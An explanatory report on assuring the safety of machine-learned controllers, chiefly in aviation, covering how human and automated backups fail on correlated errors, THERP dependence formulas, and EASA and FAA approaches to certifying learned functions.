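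Computer assistance can also help with difficult cases. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists looked at earlier images of women whose cancers had been missed at screening. They identified 32% of the 31 cancers without the tool and 42% with it, although the tool marked only 16 of them. With the tool, they also recalled 24% of healthy women, up from 17%. An assessment would overstate the tool's benefit if it counted only missed cancers, and understate it if it studied only the tool's failures.

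These tools date from the 1990s and early 2000s, but the same pattern appears with current AI models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Three people judged each question, and the most common answer counted. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, they were right on 20.6%. With a different kind of help from Google's Gemini model, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. These comparisons were not randomised, but they show how a trial that reports only overall accuracy can hide that people have become a weaker check on the model's errors.

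In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. The answers helped them considerably when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. A low-confidence warning would therefore send the right questions to people, but also showing them the model's answers would add little when the model is wrong, which is when people are most needed.

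### Do image models and people misread the same images?

Even an operator who never sees the controller's output may struggle with the same inputs. Vision researchers measure this overlap by showing the same images to people and models and counting how often both are right or both are wrong. Two observers with high accuracy agree often by chance, so Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for that. Their measure, error consistency, is

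κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Error consistency is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both observers err on exactly the same images. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the consistency between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, was only 0.068. It was 0.331 between people and more than 0.7 between some pairs of networks. A person would then have looked like a much better backup for a network than a second network.

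Newer models make more human-like errors than older ones. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that models trained on more data narrowed the gap. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), the most human-like errors came from Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) reported that Imagen's errors had a consistency of 0.31 with people's, compared with an average of 0.43 between people. They attributed Imagen's score largely to its low-resolution input. Blurring the images given to another model raised its consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, because the model could no longer use fine detail that people hardly see in a brief glimpse. A designer who wants a controller to fail on different inputs from its operator therefore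 has some reason to keep the camera images sharp.

Some recent models are now at least as consistent with people as people are with each other on at least one task. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, asked 45 models to name objects from black silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, and four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, had a consistency with people of 0.54 to 0.59, compared with 0.489 between people. The other 30 were below 0.489, so greater accuracy does not by itself make a model's errors resemble people's. The ranking of individual models is uncertain because the test used only 80 images.

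The overlap also depends on the conditions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a range of mostly older models on distorted images. People's errors matched each other's better than they matched those of almost any model. Models trained on both images and text came closest to people overall. Under heavy blur or noise, the consistency between people's errors and those of convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, fell almost to zero. An assessor who measured the overlap in clear weather therefore could not assume it would be the same in fog.

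### What the overlap means for a human backup

If a person and a model each get a share e of images wrong, the person also gets wrong a share

e + κ(1 − e)

of the model's errors. With e = 1%, a consistency of 0.068 means that the person misses about 8% of the model's errors. At 0.31 it is about 32%, and at 0.55 about 55%. These figures only illustrate the scale, since the experiments used images that people misread far more than 1% of the time, often after a glimpse of a fifth of a second.

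Rising overlap between human and machine errors therefore makes a human a less effective backup, at least for errors of perception. But operators can more easily anticipate errors like their own. A driver who can barely see the road in fog, for example, has an obvious reason to distrust the camera.

Error consistency (κ) between people and a model can fall without people catching more of the model's errors. Wolff and colleagues show that κ has to approach zero as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose people misread 28% of images, a model misreads 1%, and people misread every image in that 1%. κ is only 0.05, yet people would correct none of the model's errors. Such cases are becoming more relevant because the best models already match or beat the best human observers on the artificial distortions that Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed for *LAION-C*. An assessor needs the share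 of the model's errors that people would catch, and κ alone does not give it.

Nor does it help that a person could see the object if the person isn't checking for it, as in the Volvo experiment.

### THERP's formulas for dependence

Human reliability analysts have long had a way to adjust for linked errors. THERP, the handbook method for nuclear plants, has five levels of dependence between one task and the next. Let N be the basic probability of failing the second task. Given a failure on the first, the formulas are:

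| Dependence | Probability of failing the second task | With N = 0.01 | With N = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result cannot fall below 0.05 at low dependence, about 0.14 at moderate dependence or 0.5 at high dependence, however good the operator is. Once an analyst has chosen one of these levels, further training that reduces N from 0.01 to 0.001 makes almost no difference to the result.

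THERP's developers made these formulas for successive human tasks, such as one technician calibrating two sensors or a second person checking the first person's work. Analysts choose the level of dependence by judging, for example, how close together the tasks are in time and place and whether the same people do them. Nobody has calibrated the formulas for dependence between a machine and a person.

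Each of the three middle formulas can be written as N + k(1 − N), with k equal to 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2. This has the same form as the error-consistency formula, with k in place of κ. On this scale, ResNet-50's 0.068 would lie near low dependence, Imagen's 0.31 between moderate and high, and the best models on silhouettes just above high. This comparison covers only shared difficulty in recognising images. Complacency and steering would add to the dependence, so low dependence would be hard to defend for an operator who watches a modern controller's output all day.

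### Three barriers

Suppose a learned controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour. A monitor can trigger a safe action by itself, and an operator is the last resort. In separate tests, the monitor missed 1% of dangerous situations and the operator missed 1%. Multiplying the three figures gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the calculation should use conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(controller fails) × P(monitor misses, given that failure) × P(operator misses, given both earlier failures).

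Suppose the monitor misses 10% of this controller's actual failures, and the operator misses 15% of those that get past the monitor, which is THERP's moderate dependence:

| Assumption | Monitor misses | Operator misses | Unrecovered failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Moderate dependence for the operator | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| High dependence for the operator | 0.10 | 0.51 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

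With moderate dependence, the rate is 150 times higher than under independence. This increase takes it from well below aviation's objective of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure condition to 15 times that objective. The two changes behind the increase each look small, since the monitor still catches nine failures in ten and the operator catches most of the rest.

The operator's original 1% failure probability may also describe a different task. If the tests included an alarm, they measured how people respond to alarms, but the operator in this calculation faces only the failures that the monitor missed, which come without an alarm. With the 28% from the Volvo experiment, which also involved failures without an alarm, the rate would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

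### How to measure the conditional figures

The most direct method is to collect the machine's real failures and test people on them, as Alberdi and colleagues did. For the three barriers, engineers would first run the monitor on recorded controller failures to find its miss rate. They would then use a simulator to replay the missed failures for operators, with the displays and surroundings they would have had.

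At the rates above, such a failure gets past the monitor once every 100,000 hours, so collecting 20 would take about 2 million hours of operation. Engineers can find more by simulation or from older versions of the controller, but those may differ from the failures of the current version. If 20 operators each face a different failure and all recover, the miss probability is at most 14%, at 95% confidence. If three of them miss, the observed rate is exactly 15%, but the upper bound is 34%. Testing 20 people on one recorded failure would show how people differ, but it would provide almost no evidence about other failures.

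The test also has to preserve the operator's normal expectations. Someone who meets a failure every few minutes will soon start watching for the next one, so each participant should ideally face only one failure, after a long period of normal operation. Engineers can correct for an unrealistic mix of easy and difficult failures by measuring performance on each group separately and weighting the results by how often each occurs in service. Strigini and colleagues do this for hypothetical readers, who miss 23.5% of cancers in a trial where 20% of the cancers are difficult, and 18.9% in practice, where 10% are difficult. The correction does not account for any change in people's behaviour when failures become rarer.

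A control group that faces the same situations without the controller's output would show which remedy to try. If this group also misses the failures, the situations are hard to perceive, and operators need information from another sensor. If it catches failures that operators with the output miss, the output is misleading people, and designers should change when or how they show it. Instructions alone may not be enough, since readers in the mammography trial were told to examine the images in the normal way before looking at the tool's marks. Software could withhold the marks until the reader has recorded a first decision, but this would not work for a pilot supervising a landing, because the controller's output is already moving the aeroplane.

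## What do regulators accept for learned functions?

Few applicants would measure how often operators miss a controller's errors unless a regulator required it. In aviation, most requirements for learned functions are still drafts, and Europe's are more detailed than those of the United States.

### Europe's draft rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They contain general specifications for systems that assist or work alongside people. A second proposal will apply these specifications to each area of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but in September 2026 AVweb still described it as a future step.

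Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* outlines the first proposal. Applicants would have to assess the risks from ordinary failures and AI-specific hazards before requesting authorisation. EASA would initially limit how critical an AI function could be and would not let a certified system continue learning in service. Developers would retrain the model offline and release each new version through a controlled, documented change. The ban on learning in service makes the other requirements workable, because a failure probability measured in tests applies only to the version tested.

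After manufacturers proposed neural networks for small aircraft, EASA issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). It requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which otherwise has no legal force. The second issue of the concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, came out in March 2024. EASA is basing its new rules on this paper, so the paper's objectives are a good guide to what the rules will require.

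### From test results to failure probabilities

EASA wants a system with a learned component to be at least as safe as an equivalent conventional one. Its first safety objective keeps the usual assessment and adds steps for the learned component. Applicants have to list the ways the component can fail and choose performance measures that show how reliable it is. If the assessment is quantitative, those measures must give a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure. Pai expected regulators to ask for both an assurance level and a failure probability, and EASA does so when the assessment is quantitative.

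The estimate has to allow for the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error rate on the data used to develop it and its error rate on new data. If a sign detector misses 8% of signs in its development images, and the gap has a statistical upper bound of 2 percentage points, the assessment would use a miss rate of 10%.

Engineers next work out how the ordinary software around the network changes that figure. EASA notes that this software usually improves performance. A vote over several images, as in Pai's taxiing example, helps far less if the network misses the same sign in all of them. EASA does not mention this in its suggested steps, but it does suggest searching for parts of the operating domain where errors are concentrated, which could reveal signs that the network always misses. EASA also acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety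 analysis is difficult and needs more research.

EASA distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Noise in the sensors or labels can't be eliminated, so applicants have to assess its effect on the whole system and allow for it cautiously in calculations. Gaps in the training data are a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. EASA addresses them through learning assurance, which is planned work on the data, training and tests, similar to development assurance for software. The main protection against training data that lack half-shaded signs is therefore a careful process for checking that the data are complete. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) proposes a way to derive a component's operating domain from the planned operation of the whole system, and demonstrates it on a collision-avoidance system.

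If an applicant duplicates a function to make it more reliable, EASA wants evidence that the duplication works, such as a check that the separate items have uncorrelated errors. Its safety-assessment guidance does not specify a test method or a maximum correlation. The small networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained on different images would clearly have failed such a check. Better networks might pass, but showing this could take as much test data as testing the pair as a single system.

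Two further objectives apply after the system enters service. Applicants must decide in advance which data to record, and set targets and thresholds for checking that their design assumptions still hold. If the records show more fog than the applicant assumed, for example, the failure probability needs recalculating. EASA suggests repeating the original safety analysis with service data.

None of these objectives includes a probability that the user will catch an error. In the same paper, EASA rules out systems that could make users too reliant to oversee them properly. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is the right question, but an applicant could still answer it with expert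 judgement, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX.

### No learned component above level C

The strictest part of the 2024 guidance is its limit on development assurance levels. EASA will at first accept learned components only up to level C, or level D if the model learned from unlabelled data. The table compares this limit with the amount of testing needed to support each safety objective by the rule of three:

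| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objective per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | EASA's initial position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Accepts learned components |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Accepts them if trained on labelled data |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | Does not accept them |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | Does not accept them |

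EASA's stated reasons are that it has little operational experience with its guidance, and that methods for meeting some of the objectives at the highest levels do not exist yet. The number of hours in the table may be another reason. A large test programme could perhaps reach 300,000 hours, especially with help from simulation, but almost no product could reach 30 million hours before it enters service.

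Designers of conventional systems can sometimes develop an item to a lower level because an independent item backs it up. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a learned component, so an applicant could not get around a limit on level by putting two level C networks in one component and counting them together as level B. EASA does let applicants assign different levels to different learned components in the same system. Its wording seems to leave open whether a level C learned component could contribute to a more critical function if a conventional channel provided most of the protection.

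### Oversight when no crew is present

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system gives information or advice, and a person decides and acts. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions, but the user can intervene in any of them. At Level 3, it has full authority, either with a remote person who can intervene when safety requires it (3A) or with nobody involved (3B). These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

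The 2024 guidance stops at Level 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the guidance that adds Level 3, and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal also covers reinforcement learning, the method used to train the InnoCube satellite's controller.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes two replacements for a crew that watches continuously. With remote oversight, a person elsewhere steps in only after an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the job of a watchful human.

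Like any human backup that depends on an alarm, remote oversight does nothing about silent errors. Delegated oversight avoids boredom and slow reactions, but it is itself a safety monitor, so an assessor would have to examine its coverage and its independence from the controller.

According to mefby, the proposed issue would also let an AI system qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual if it demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. The case for this is reasonable, because refusing a useful system can also lead to deaths. But under the 2024 limit, a reduction from B to C could let EASA consider a system it would otherwise reject, without making that system fail less often. The safety benefit would therefore need strong evidence.

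Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and expects the first approval of a Level 3B system in 2050.

### An American case: steering after touchdown

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours existing standards where they are suitable, according to Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026). Their report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, works through the safety assurance of a learned function at level A, two levels above EASA's limit. The FAA sponsored the report but does not treat it as policy.

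The hypothetical system keeps an aeroplane in the middle of the runway after touchdown. It could be useful if the pilots were incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each feed a separate perception unit. In each unit, a filter rejects images that are too unlike the training data. A neural network then estimates the aeroplane's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

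The researchers began with two hazards for the whole system, loss of steering and incorrect steering. They treated both as catastrophic whether or not a person could override the autopilot, so they did not count on a pilot to recover. They then traced these hazards to the perception units, which could supply no data or dangerously misleading data.

At the lowest level, Paul and colleagues give two examples of how a network could contribute. Noise or distortion missing from the training data might lead to a wrong estimate. A change such as a recalibrated camera might make the images so unfamiliar that the filter blocks them and the network produces nothing. Paul and colleagues also count a wrong answer to a normal but previously unseen image as a failure condition, even though the network is working as designed. Their assessment therefore covers performance insufficiencies, which the FAA's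 usual definition of failure leaves out.

The researchers responded to these failures in two ways. First, they required the training data to include every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output. But no training set can cover every image, and a single network cannot detect that its own answer to a new image is wrong. Second, then, they used three perception units and required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row.

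The ten-cycle rule detects scattered errors but may miss shared ones. If worn paint causes the same error in two networks, their outputs agree and the system announces nothing. The different camera positions may help, but Paul and colleagues do not analyse common causes or require the networks to have different training data. The rule also delays the announcement. If the system ran ten cycles a second, an aeroplane rolling at 60 metres per second would travel 60 metres before the announcement and, with a heading error of three degrees, drift about 3 metres sideways. The requirement covers only the announcement, so with nobody on board, something else has to take over the steering.

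The safety argument has three parts, called Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to certify unusual software:

- **Intent:** the requirements describe what the system's users and other stakeholders want.
- **Correctness:** the finished component meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the component that the requirements did not call for has no unacceptable effect.

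Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because nobody can identify the weights that the requirements did not call for. The researchers instead require every identified failure condition to have a mitigation, either in the learned component or in the equipment that uses its output. They conclude that no part of the component can then cause unacceptable harm. This follows only if the list of failure conditions is complete, which they acknowledge is hard to prove for real-world systems.

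The argument also lacks a failure probability, which a level A function needs. The researchers illustrated it with a small public network trained on simulated images of a single runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The network's average squared error was four to six times as high at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. This measure combines errors in position and angle, so an assessor could not use it to calculate how often the aeroplane would leave the runway. Paul and colleagues list how to quantify a network's failure probability among their open problems. Their case is a useful template for organising evidence, but it does not show that a learned function can meet an objective of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

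### Has any learned function been certified?

The leading candidate is a traffic detector from Daedalean, a company that develops machine-learning systems for aircraft. The aeroplane version, PilotEye, scans camera images for birds, gliders, parachutes and other hazards, and alerts the pilot, who still decides what to do. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in October 2025 that PilotEye backs up existing traffic-avoidance systems.

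Daedalean is seeking certification at level C, the highest that EASA currently allows. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that EASA and the FAA had finished two of four audits by June 2025 and that certification was due by the end of that year. The date later moved to early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, which cited EASA's AI programme manager. In September 2026, EASA still described aviation as exploring AI assistance for aircrew. This suggests the approval had not yet come, although EASA did not name the product.

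Level C makes sense for a detector that adds to the pilot's lookout, but only if the pilot keeps looking. The service monitoring that EASA requires should therefore also check for complacency, for instance by recording how often pilots spot traffic before the alert.

Certifying Daedalean's detector would set a precedent for learned functions that advise pilots, but a much weaker one for learned controllers. The detector does not steer the aircraft, and a crew that ignores it loses only a source of information.

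The standards that applicants would use are also unfinished. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983 / ED-324. The standard was still in preparation when EASA issued its guidance in March 2024, and EASA planned to use it to fill in the methods for meeting the guidance's objectives.

### Cars and nuclear plants

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification for AI in cars. It builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which covers harm caused by insufficient performance. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI and support them with a structured argument. A car's safety case therefore clearly covers the failure to detect a pedestrian, even if every component is working.

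United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver looks away. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must stop itself, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. A fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, so ten is well above the minimum. Stopping is a much easier fallback for a car than for an aircraft.

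In the American nuclear test for digital protection systems, applicants assume that a shared software error has disabled every channel. This test would also suit a learned protection system, because the applicant would not need to know how often its networks fail together.

### Should learned functions stay in minor roles?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers. It told Halldale that regulators should not give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work, and that a system is unsuitable if nobody can follow how it reaches its outputs. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks from the cockpit, including a traffic detector that only gives advice.

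A milder version of this position is easier to defend: learned functions have almost no service record in aircraft, and using them first where failures do little harm is a sensible way to build one. But a human decision-maker protects the aircraft only if they react to the controller's errors in time. Many drivers in the Volvo experiment did not react in time, although they had full authority to brake.

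Others believe that learned functions can fill critical roles if the system is suitably designed. Their strongest example is a learned controller with a simple conventional backup that engineers can verify, because most of the safety argument then depends on the backup. The runway system is a weaker example, since all three of its perception channels are learned and could make the same mistake. EASA's limit is well justified for a network that has to meet a level A or B objective by itself. The evidence does not support banning learned controllers from all critical functions, at least where a verified backup can always bring the machine to a safe state.

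EASA intends to revisit its limit as experience grows, but service records will accumulate slowly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take ten years to accumulate the 30 million failure-free hours needed for a level B objective, and any retraining could restart the count.
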